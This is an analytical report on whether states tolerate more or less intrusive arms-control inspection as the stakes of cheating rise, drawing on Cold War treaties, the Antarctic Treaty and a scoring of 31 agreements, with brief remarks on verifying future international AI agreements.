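# How tolerance for intrusive verification depends on the stakes of cheating

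## Verification, intrusiveness and stakes

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test, deploy or keep. A party may be able to cheat in secret, so negotiators usually also have to settle how each side will find out what the others are doing. These arrangements vary widely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing inspection system. START, the 1991 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces, came with a 74-page protocol on inspections.

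States accept intrusive inspection in some cases and refuse it in others. One possible explanation is that they accept it only where an undetected violation would matter little. If so, states are least willing to accept verification in the agreements that need it most, a claim this report calls the verification paradox. The claim also bears on newer agreements, such as those on AI. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the political feasibility of international AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying.

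### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that party is keeping the agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, breaks the process into steps. Satellites and inspectors supply data, which analysts use to assess the other side's forces. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows a violation and whether the violation matters, a step Woolf describes as essentially political.

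*Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the 1979 SALT II treaty, which forbade either superpower to change the throw-weight of an existing intercontinental missile (roughly, the payload it can lift) by more than 5 per cent. If the available instruments could establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence, better instruments would improve the figure, but they would not settle whether an even chance of a small violation justifies a public accusation. A more sensitive monitoring system would also produce more false alarms.

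The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 depended partly on a judgement of this kind. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed sending inspectors. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government thought it should accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

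### From satellites to access anywhere

A verification measure is more intrusive the more access it gives to a state's sites, records and people, the more often it is used, and the less notice the state gets. The table lists measures from least to most intrusive. Its examples come mainly from Woolf and from *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a guide for future negotiators by Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026).

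| Measure | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National technical means | A state uses its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, without the other side's cooperation | The US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defences |
| Declarations | The inspected state reports the number, type and location of the items under limits | Data exchanges under START |
| Sensors and seals | Cameras, detectors and tamper-evident seals stay behind between visits | Civilian nuclear plants under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
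| Routine inspection of declared sites | Inspectors check listed places against the declaration | The Chemical Weapons Convention, as a rule no more than three times in ten years |
| Permanent presence | Inspectors stay at a factory gate and check what comes out | One missile plant in each country under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet one at Votkinsk |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go at short notice to a suspected site, at another party's request | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
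| Access anywhere at any time | Inspectors choose the place and the moment | South Africa, after it dismantled its nuclear weapons |

The order is rough. Diplomats customarily call satellites "non-intrusive", which SIPRI finds strange. By the same usage, neighbours who photographed a home from the air, read the owner's post, tapped the telephone and questioned every departing visitor would not be intruding, because they had not stepped over the fence. Satellites changed mainly in their legitimacy. The phrase "national technical means" entered US-Soviet agreements with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, according to SIPRI's *Verification*, and the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them.

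Broad inspection rights can also expose very little. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets parties inspect any installation on the continent, but it permits only peaceful installations there, so, as Woolf observes, an inspector learns nothing about anyone's forces unless someone is already cheating. START gave inspectors a narrower but much more intrusive right to pick a deployed missile at short notice and confirm how many warheads it carried.

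The amount of intrusion needed to verify a limit with a given level of confidence depends on what is being limited. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Plants that make the material are large, few and slow, whereas turning finished material into a bomb is a small job that could be done at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing. To have the same chance of catching a violation, inspectors checking for bomb-making would need to see more places, more often and more closely.

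States rarely agree to the most intrusive measures, at the bottom of the table. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that only 13 of the 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements were challenge verifications. Even when states admit inspectors, treaty protocols tend to forbid anything the text does not explicitly allow. Some agreements also provide for managed access, which lets the inspected state shield its secrets, for instance by covering equipment, while still allowing inspectors to check compliance.

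### What the stakes are made of

"The stakes of cheating" can mean the temptation to cheat or the harm from undetected cheating. The temptation is what a violator would gain from a violation that goes undetected long enough to succeed. The harm is what the other parties would lose from the same violation.

Coe and Vaynman give temptation an exact form. In their model a state that has promised not to arm can invest in secret, and its temptation in any one period is

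δλ(W − V) − k

Here W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapon, V is what it can expect if the other side catches and punishes it, λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, k is the cost of that work, and δ is a discount for waiting. As an invented example that ignores the discount, if W is 100, V is 40, k is 2 and λ is one in ten, the temptation is 4. If λ is three in ten, as for a state with better engineers, the temptation is 16. So temptation depends on how fast a state could succeed as well as on the size of the prize.

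The harm a violation does depends heavily on what the victims can still do about it. US officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation, meaning one large enough to change what the other side could safely do, in time to respond and offset it. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point when a response would come too late. A state that could rebuild its own forces in six months loses little from a violation that takes five years to become militarily significant, however much the violator hoped to gain. With AI, the window might be very short. Daley remarks that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

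The temptation to cheat and the harm cheating would do often rise together, most obviously as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues note that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads would matter much less than hiding 10 per cent of 100, even though it would conceal 400 weapons rather than ten. In a world with no declared nuclear weapons, one or two hidden ones could be decisive.

Some violations do hardly any military harm but still do political damage. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the ABM Treaty required such radars to be on the country's edge and face outward. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that the Soviet Union chose the site for convenience and that the radar could not have helped much in defending Soviet territory. The United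 States needed no military countermeasure but still pursued the matter in full force, which Podvig and Woolf find understandable because the radar raised fair questions about Soviet compliance with other agreements. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes a subtler harm: a government that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other tools against it.

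Inspection can also harm the inspected state by revealing more than its compliance, and this harm is called the disclosure cost. Some of it is unavoidable because, according to SIPRI, hardly any monitoring device can be built to pick up only evidence about the treaty. President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal would have let the United States and the Soviet Union freely photograph each other's territory from the air. The flights could have eased fears in Washington of a surprise attack, but the photographs would also have given US Strategic Air Command the accurate Soviet targets it was short of. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that its security suffers. Disclosure costs can also be commercial, and the IAEA's precautions at civilian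 nuclear plants mostly protect business secrets such as process designs.

The harm a state suffers from disclosing secrets to inspectors does not necessarily rise with the stakes of cheating. A very dangerous weapon might be made at an isolated plant with nothing else worth hiding, while a minor one might be kept in the middle of a military headquarters. Any test of whether high stakes lead states to refuse inspections therefore has to rule out the possibility that they refused to protect other secrets nearby.

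### Inspection demanded and inspection tolerated

How much inspection a state demands of others is poor evidence of how much it would tolerate at home. In public, the United States was keener on intrusive verification than the Soviet Union. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the 1985 book, reports a count of superpower verification proposals in which 20 of the 22 American ones included intrusive measures, compared with 6 of the 9 Soviet ones. Yet when a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists running around their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed might not enjoy "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

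States have sometimes proposed inspections without meaning them to take place. During the SALT talks of around 1970, President Nixon told the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, to call for on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known the condition had little or no chance of being accepted. Soviet negotiators attached inspection offers to plans for general and complete disarmament that nobody expected to be adopted. Proposals are therefore much weaker evidence of what states will accept than signed agreements, and signed agreements are somewhat weaker evidence than inspections that took place.

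### Claims that evidence could refute

As the stakes rise, does the access that states accept fall, rise, or depend on something else? Four views compete.

- States accept intrusive inspection only where cheating would gain the violator little and cost the others little.
- Higher stakes bring stricter inspection, because no government will give up important weapons on trust.
- The obstacle is disclosure cost, and states will accept inspection even at high stakes if it does not reveal too much else.
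- Domestic politics sets the standard, because legislators, officials and armed forces at home decide how much inspection is enough.

Each of these views could be wrong. If states have opened forces central to their security to foreign inspectors, the claim that they accept inspection only when the stakes are low is false as a general rule. Bans on very dangerous weapons that include no inspection count against the claim that greater danger leads to stricter verification. The disclosure view is doubtful if states with little else to hide keep refusing inspection, or if states with a great deal to hide keep agreeing to it. And if a country's standard for adequate verification stays the same when the opposition takes power, domestic politics explains less than proponents of that view think.

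The obvious test is to compare the stakes of treaties with the strictness of their inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University that covers arms control agreements since 1817. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) used it in *Trust but Quantify* to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. However, a list of agreements leaves out every negotiation that failed, including those that failed because one side would not admit inspectors.

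Leaving out failed negotiations could reverse the answer. For example, ten negotiations over very dangerous weapons might produce eight collapses over inspection and two treaties with strict inspection, while ten over unimportant weapons all produce treaties with light inspection. Strictness would rise with the stakes across the twelve treaties, even though states facing high stakes usually refused inspection. The 1963 test ban is a real example. A list of treaties would include it as a nuclear agreement that states could verify with their own instruments, but would omit the proposed underground ban, which needed inspectors.

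Including the failures in the count helps, but someone then has to decide why each one failed. When SIPRI's book came out in 1985, bans on all nuclear tests and on chemical weapons were under negotiation but unsigned. The reason governments, almost always Western ones, gave most often was that they could not yet verify the bans adequately. This reason was sometimes sincere, but in the same period the Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, while other analysts made a strong case that it would be highly verifiable. One study of the administration concluded that many of the officials raising the objection already opposed any such ban.

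## The view that states accept inspection only where cheating matters little

Writers who hold this view usually argue more broadly that arms control of any kind succeeds only where little depends on it. The claim about inspection follows as a special case.

### Enemies who cannot agree and friends who need not

The best-known version of this view is the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox". In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray argues that the more reason nations have to fight each other, the less interest they take in arms control. Bauer, writing later on conventional arms, summarized the position by calling arms control "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible".

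On this view, governments arm because of political quarrels, so neither side will give up weapons it thinks it needs while a quarrel lasts. Once the quarrel fades, both sides want fewer weapons anyway, and a treaty records a decision they have more or less made already. Gray liked to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Keith Payne quotes the line in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) and adds that hostile authoritarian states will not oblige Washington by "giving up power they believe to be critical" to their goals. Dodge points to the US-Soviet agreements of 1972, after which Moscow greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads.

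The argument applies to inspectors only if we add that a government planning to keep a forbidden weapon has every reason to shut out people who might find it, while a government with no such plan loses little by admitting them. This step also changes the variable from how hostile two states are, in Gray's paradox, to how much depends on a secret violation, in the verification paradox. The two variables differ because even bitter enemies can have very little at stake in a particular place.

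Hostility alone is a poor guide to when states sign agreements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, list the first SALT agreements of 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 as products of good relations, but the INF Treaty of 1987 as a product of tense ones. A defender of Gray could reply that relations were already improving by 1987, since Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for two years. That reply is circular unless evidence other than the treaty shows the improvement, and President Reagan's advisers were far from sure of it. Three months before the signing, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), they were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

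Vaynman's book, which draws on a catalogue of about 225 agreements since 1713, attributes agreements to doubt about the other side, often after political upheaval there, and not to mild rivalry. It therefore supports Gray less than its explanation of why determined enemies sign nothing might suggest. States that confidently expect restraint from each other can manage without a treaty. If a change of leader makes them less sure, they hedge with a formal agreement and light monitoring, such as exchanges of reports. States that confidently expect cheating avoid agreements altogether. If an upheaval makes them less sure, they may risk a deal, but only with heavy monitoring. For example, a government that thought its rival 90 per cent likely to have strong incentives to cheat might lower its estimate to 60 per cent. It would still think such incentives more likely than not, but a closely inspected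 deal might now be worth trying.

This contradicts the low-stakes view on the point that matters most here. If states accept inspection only where cheating matters little, the most intrusive inspection should appear between states with little reason to cheat. Vaynman expects it between states that suspect each other of having strong reasons to. (Amy Nelson uses the phrase "arms control paradox" for yet another claim, that uncertainty makes agreements more necessary and also much harder to reach.)

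Danger can also make states want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the Cuban missile crisis to make the threat of nuclear war clear, and that today's great powers show little interest in arms control partly because failing to agree has not yet seemed harmful. Enemies may want a treaty for competitive reasons too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives the example of the naval agreements between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain limited Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength.

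Even where good relations and agreements go together, each may cause the other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) repeats the critics' paradox but answers that restraint in arms can itself improve relations. Dodge, however, considers that belief a myth.

### Treaties that ask for little

Another argument for the low-stakes view starts from states' good record of keeping treaties. In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars observed that states generally comply with international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violators, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones they can keep.

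They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who has cut music funding. She attends thirty concerts, finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the rest, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that orchestras with less rehearsal will choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can answer a violation by suspending cooperation. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, and the threat of permanent suspension is enough for cuts of up to about 37 per cent. No threat of this kind deters cheating on deeper cuts, because the temptation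 to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

The example is about punishment, but the same arithmetic shows why inspection matters. Suppose a state that cheats gains an extra G in each period until the other side notices, and then loses L in every later period because cooperation has ended. If the other side notices after one period, the paper's discount factor of 0.95 makes those later losses add up to L × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 19L, so the state does better by complying as long as G is less than 19L. If the other side needs five periods to notice, the state gains G five times and its losses start later, so complying is better only while G is less than about 3.4L. States that refuse inspectors, and so detect cheating slowly, can sustain only the shallower treaties.

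Several Cold War treaties were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based intercontinental missiles with several warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. Both agreements relied on national technical means for verification. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and Downs and colleagues report that it also had the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

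START and the INF Treaty are harder to reconcile with the low-stakes view, because they combined deep cuts with intrusive inspection. START reduced the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues are unsure how deep these treaties really were, since the political system that had built the Soviet arsenal no longer existed by the time they wrote. They remark that nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing German behaviour during the Second World War with German behaviour after it. A supporter of the low-stakes view could use this argument to explain away both treaties, but it is more convincing for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before.

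The selection argument also implies that if deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, the deep treaties that states do sign should have more of it. Downs and colleagues found that enforcement in world trade and European integration strengthened as commitments grew. If inspection follows the same pattern, signed treaties will be evidence against the low-stakes view, and the best evidence for it will be failed negotiations.

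### Antarctica, open at all times

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 comes closest to a pure example of this view. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep the continent free of military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article VII makes all areas, stations and equipment there, as well as ships and aircraft where they load and unload, "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The countries inspect each other because there is no international inspectorate.

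Inspections under the Antarctic Treaty began soon after it took effect. William Muntean, a former US diplomat, describes their history in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024). New Zealand inspected two American stations in 1963, and the next year the United States inspected several stations, two of them Soviet. Countries had carried out 60 inspections by early 2024. In 2020 an American team notified a Chinese, an Italian and a South Korean station roughly 36 hours before reaching the first of them. All three let the inspectors into every part of the site, and the team found no weapons and no violations.

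The practice has continued despite poor relations between the great powers. In January 2026 American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations unannounced (Muntean, *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, 2026). The treaty parties "welcomed the report" when they met in Hiroshima that May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

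Antarctica therefore helps separate the effect of stakes from the effect of hostility. The Soviet Union generally opposed inspection during the Cold War, yet it accepted unlimited inspection on a continent where no party kept weapons. It was equally hostile to the United States in both settings, so something about the place must explain the difference. American negotiators hoped the example would spread. Their leader, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that the inspections would give practical experience for future treaties, and the US government was thinking of treaties on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. But the example did not spread quickly, and four years later negotiators in the test ban talks still could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

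In Antarctica, cheating mattered little and inspection gave away almost nothing. Either fact, or both, could explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection there, so the case is not clear evidence that low stakes were the reason.

The stakes in Antarctica were not low for everyone. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and they insisted on the bans because they did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from territory they could not control. A hidden base could have done real harm to Argentina or New Zealand. But the temptation to cheat was probably low, because a superpower had easier places to put a missile. If so, Antarctica supports a narrower claim, that states readily accept inspection where they have little wish to cheat, even if a violation would badly hurt some of their neighbours.

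### When nobody asks

Low stakes make inspection easy to grant, but they also give other states little reason to ask for it. Antarctica has had sixty inspections in about six decades, roughly one a year for the entire continent. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* records that Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station there, went without an inspection on the ground for more than a quarter of a century after 1983. Countries have also neglected less demanding duties. In the ten years before the 2023 treaty meeting, only 10 of the 29 parties with a vote filed their annual report every year, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022.

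Even when inspections take place, they may have little to do with weapons. The 2020 American inspection team included national security experts, but the main concern in its report was that emergencies at nearby stations could draw on the limited resources of McMurdo, the large American base.

If the low-stakes view is right, states will grant wide access when little is at stake, but few others will use it. As the stakes rise, other states will press harder for access and be refused. Inspection rights on paper should therefore weaken as the stakes rise, while the number of inspections carried out might be highest somewhere in the middle, where suspicion is strong enough to justify the trouble and the weapons are not so important that a state will insist on hiding them. A researcher who counts only rights, or only visits, could easily mistake one pattern for the other.

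The view also predicts that a single government will open the places where cheating would gain it little and close those where cheating would gain it a lot. The nuclear-armed states' voluntary offers to let the IAEA into civilian plants seem to fit that prediction, as does the absence of inspectors from the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Access to a site should also shrink if the site becomes more valuable, and Antarctica may provide a test of this. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, finds that Chinese research stations there now play an important part in the rivalry with the United States over space. The view predicts that China will start turning inspectors away as its stations gain military value, so continued access would count against it.

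A single case of a state letting inspectors examine forces central to its security would disprove this view, though several such cases could still be consistent with the weaker claim that high stakes make inspection less likely. The view would also be much less convincing if states often refused inspection where they had little to gain by cheating. Both tests require judging the stakes by what governments believed before they decided whether to accept inspection. Otherwise, a supporter of the view can always treat a state's acceptance as evidence that cheating mattered little.

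## The view that higher stakes bring stricter inspection

A government that could lose a war to a hidden weapon has good reason to demand inspectors before it gives up its own arms. If governments act on that reason, rivals facing a dangerous weapon will either agree to strict inspection or sign nothing, and inspection will be strictest in the treaties where cheating would do the most harm.

### Ten hidden warheads

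Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's chief science adviser, gave this idea its best-known form around 1960. He wanted to break a deadlock in which the Soviet Union feared that foreign inspectors would locate the military targets its secrecy protected, while the United States feared that the Soviet Union would secretly keep weapons. Wiesner proposed starting with modest arms cuts and modest inspection, then increasing both together.

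Modest inspection is enough at first because hidden weapons matter less while arsenals are large. Ten hidden warheads add 1 per cent to a permitted force of 1,000 and 20 per cent to a force of 50, but they could be decisive against a rival that has none. Inspectors could safely miss ten warheads when the permitted force is 1,000, but they would have to find almost all of them when the rival has none.

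Wiesner also worked through an example in which two sides each keep 200 missiles in hardened silos. If half of an attacker's missiles land within a mile of their targets, the attacker needs about 1,000 for a 90 per cent chance of leaving its victim with only ten. Since it has 200 legally, it must build the other 800 in secret, and Wiesner thought that fairly light inspection would catch a programme of that size. But at the same five-to-one ratio, an attacker would need only 80 secret missiles if each side were allowed 20, and eight if each were allowed two.

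Analysts call the graph of this argument the Wiesner curve. As SIPRI describes it, the permitted number of weapons falls over time, the uncertainty that each side can accept falls with it, and the amount of inspection rises. The graph has no units and ends at a small permanent force. Wiesner wanted to keep that force partly because physical evidence of past nuclear production could not rule out 50 to 500 undeclared large weapons. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time magazine, uses similar reasoning to argue that arms cuts should leave each side with enough weapons that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm them.

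SIPRI considers Wiesner's curve almost certainly wrong as a general description. If fewer weapons call for more inspection, more weapons should call for less, yet both superpowers' arsenals grew after 1961 while demands for verification became stricter. Wiesner assumed that distrust would stay constant, but SIPRI suspects that fear rises and falls with the level of armaments. Countries that had already dismantled most of their weapons would presumably trust each other more than they did at first; otherwise they would have stopped disarming long before.

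The historical test is weaker than it looks, because much else changed in those years. SIPRI itself reports that the United States did not have many more nuclear weapons in 1984 than in 1960, though they were far more accurate and reliable. The argument about trust is stronger, but it addresses only the chance that someone cheats, not the harm cheating would do. If disarmament cut the chance of cheating from one in ten to one in a hundred but made a hidden weapon a hundred times more harmful, the expected loss would still rise tenfold.

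### Looking for the last few weapons

Later work on complete nuclear disarmament makes it possible to put rough numbers on the curve. Fetter's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1996) and a 1998 draft with the same title examined what inspectors could realistically establish. In one example, a country declares its warheads but substitutes fakes for some and hides the real ones. If one declared warhead in ten is fake, inspectors who examine 28 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake, since the chance that all 28 are real is 0.9²⁸, or roughly 5 per cent. The following figures extend the calculation to smaller frauds in a stock of 1,000.

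| Fakes among 1,000 declared warheads | Warheads to examine for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 28 |
| 10 | about 260 |
| 1 | 950 |

Inspectors need to open very few containers if they can tolerate a hundred missing warheads, but nearly all of them if they cannot tolerate even one. They also need a list of declared warheads to sample from. Once the declared number reaches zero, there is no list, and inspectors have to search a whole country for objects so small that several would fit in a garage.

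They could instead add up all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country ever made and check that none is missing, but the records are not accurate enough. Fetter reports that American estimates of plutonium produced or acquired came to 111.4 tons, 2.8 tons more than officials could account for. Nobody had found any sign of theft, and most of the gap probably came from fifty years of measurement and bookkeeping errors. Still, at Fetter's figure of 4 kilograms per bomb, 2.8 tons would be enough for 700 bombs. A 5 per cent error in accounting for all American or Russian bomb material would equal enough for about 5,000 bombs, and the same error for Britain, France or China would equal enough for about 100.

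These errors limit what stricter inspection can achieve. Some physical evidence survives in old reactors, but it yields estimates with errors of perhaps 10 per cent, and inspectors cannot recover a measurement that nobody took in 1955, however much access they have. Fetter concludes that inspectors could not rule out that the United States or Russia had kept a dozen bombs without giving their leaders truth serum or polygraph tests. Persbo and Bjorningstad (2008) call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand".

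Inspectors can do much better at places they know about. In the *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners tested ways of confirming that storage sites near military bases held no nuclear weapons. They combined radiation measurements with satellite images and modelled the inspections on those of existing treaties, and UNIDIR judged the approach workable. It would help with an agreement to keep warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that carry them, but it would not find the dozen bombs, because a government would hardly hide them at a site it had declared to inspectors.

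If inspection alone cannot make complete nuclear disarmament possible, governments would have to make cheating matter less. Fetter argued in 1996 that disarmament would become possible when small-scale cheating "no longer seems very likely or very important". Missile defences and promises to defend the victim of a violation might help. According to a 2010 Stimson Center paper, other countries' ability to rebuild their arsenals would make a cheater's advantage short-lived. But Fetter notes that a country allowed to keep the means of building bombs quickly is harder to distinguish from one that is secretly building them.

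South Africa's case gives some support to the idea that the standard of verification depends on the incentive to cheat. When the IAEA checked South Africa's account of its six dismantled bombs, it could have reduced the uncertainty by testing 370 tons of leftover uranium, but decided the extra confidence was not worth the expense. Fetter thinks South Africa's weak incentive to cheat made its account much more believable, and he expects inspectors to demand more of countries with stronger incentives.

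Fetter also disagrees with part of Wiesner's timetable. Light inspection in the early stages suits a secretive government, but if a country dismantles warheads unobserved, there may be no evidence of how many there were. He therefore wants the nuclear powers to begin declaring and checking their stocks while they are still large, even though errors are unimportant and governments have little reason to bother when stocks are that large.

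### Scoring 31 agreements

Wiesner and Fetter describe how much inspection governments ought to want. Wan and colleagues tried to measure how much they had written into treaties, and whether more dangerous weapons had brought stricter rules. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- the depth of access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
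- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions on national technical means

The last two carry less weight because Wan and colleagues regard them as institutional background, which does not directly verify anything.

Agreements they class as high-risk score 13.97 points more on average than those they class as low-risk. Individual scores vary much more than that.

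| Agreement | Subject | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
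| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet their scores are almost 40 points apart, nearly three times the average gap between high-risk and low-risk agreements. The biological convention scores only about 1.5 points higher than the Antarctic Treaty. Open Skies scores above the high-risk average, although it bans no weapons.

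Antarctica's score is a reason for caution about the measure, which counts the right to inspect anywhere at any time as a single mechanism. A treaty with many narrow rights can therefore easily score higher. If the score depended only on access, Antarctica would be near the top despite being one of the least dangerous settings in the database, and the average gap between high-risk and low-risk agreements would presumably shrink.

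The choice of weights matters for the same reason. Suppose two hypothetical treaties are scored on only the four variables with published weights. The first gets full marks for access and automatic inspections and nothing for the other two variables, and the second gets the reverse. Each earns 3.5 of 7 points, or 50 per cent. If the weight on access doubles to 4.0, the first treaty's score rises to 61 per cent and the second's falls to 39 per cent. Neither set of weights is wrong, which is presumably why Wan and colleagues built a tool that lets users change them.

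The study was also done quickly, as one of the products of a two-day research event in April 2026 that brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students. It includes no failed negotiations. Some of its evidence also overlaps. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* describes New START as largely similar to START, so their two high scores are closer to one observation than two.

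The danger of a weapon differs from the harm that a violation would do. By Wiesner's reasoning, START should have needed relatively little inspection, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could have tolerated a few hidden ones. Yet START has the highest score in the Uppsala figures. Those figures may show that negotiators took more care over more frightening weapons, but they do not show that inspection was stricter where states could tolerate less cheating.

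### Rivals in pairs

Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern more to political symmetry than to danger, by which they mean that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous verification from each other. Wan and colleagues also find that treaties among many countries have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

This fits the three missile treaties at the top of the table well but the Iran deal badly, since Iran accepted inspectors even though the other parties did not open their own nuclear programmes in return. A government under enough pressure, or with enough to gain, may apparently accept strict inspection even if the other side does not.

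Two companion studies from the same event examined who carries out inspections. Chennery and colleagues found that in agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. In agreements among more countries, they do so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, and international bodies carry out the rest, whether created by the treaty (26 per cent) or already existing (21 per cent). International inspectors more often have access to whole areas, while countries inspecting each other tend to get a closer look at particular items. International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, though they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

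Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of countries inspecting each other. They suggest that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. (They count 33 treaties in the data where the other two teams count 31.)

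These findings make it harder to compare dangerous weapons with less dangerous ones. All ten clauses in the data that protect national technical means from interference are in two-party treaties, so those treaties have an advantage in any score that counts such clauses. The best-known two-party treaties also concern nuclear missiles. Danger and the number of parties are therefore correlated, and 31 agreements are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. Among the treaties in the table with many members, the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons on the seabed both score far below Open Skies, whereas danger alone would predict the opposite.

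### Inspection needed and inspection accepted

Even if Wiesner was right about how much inspection a cautious government needs, the other government still has to agree to it. That government has no reason to think inspectors are less dangerous to its secrets just because its rival is afraid.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspection from the start of the nuclear age, even though the stakes were high. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control all nuclear development, with the United States giving up its own control in stages as the system began to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed, for the Soviet Union, to ban the weapons first and arrange enforcement afterwards. According to a history released by the US National Reconnaissance Office, the argument continued until 1970. Washington insisted on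 some form of on-site inspection, and Moscow usually answered that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

Moscow accepted some inspection. According to SIPRI, the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin said in 1961 that his government wanted strict control over disarmament but would not allow control over armaments. Foreign inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed but could not count the ones that remained. The Americans wanted inspectors to do both, because watching declared missiles being destroyed would not reveal hidden ones.

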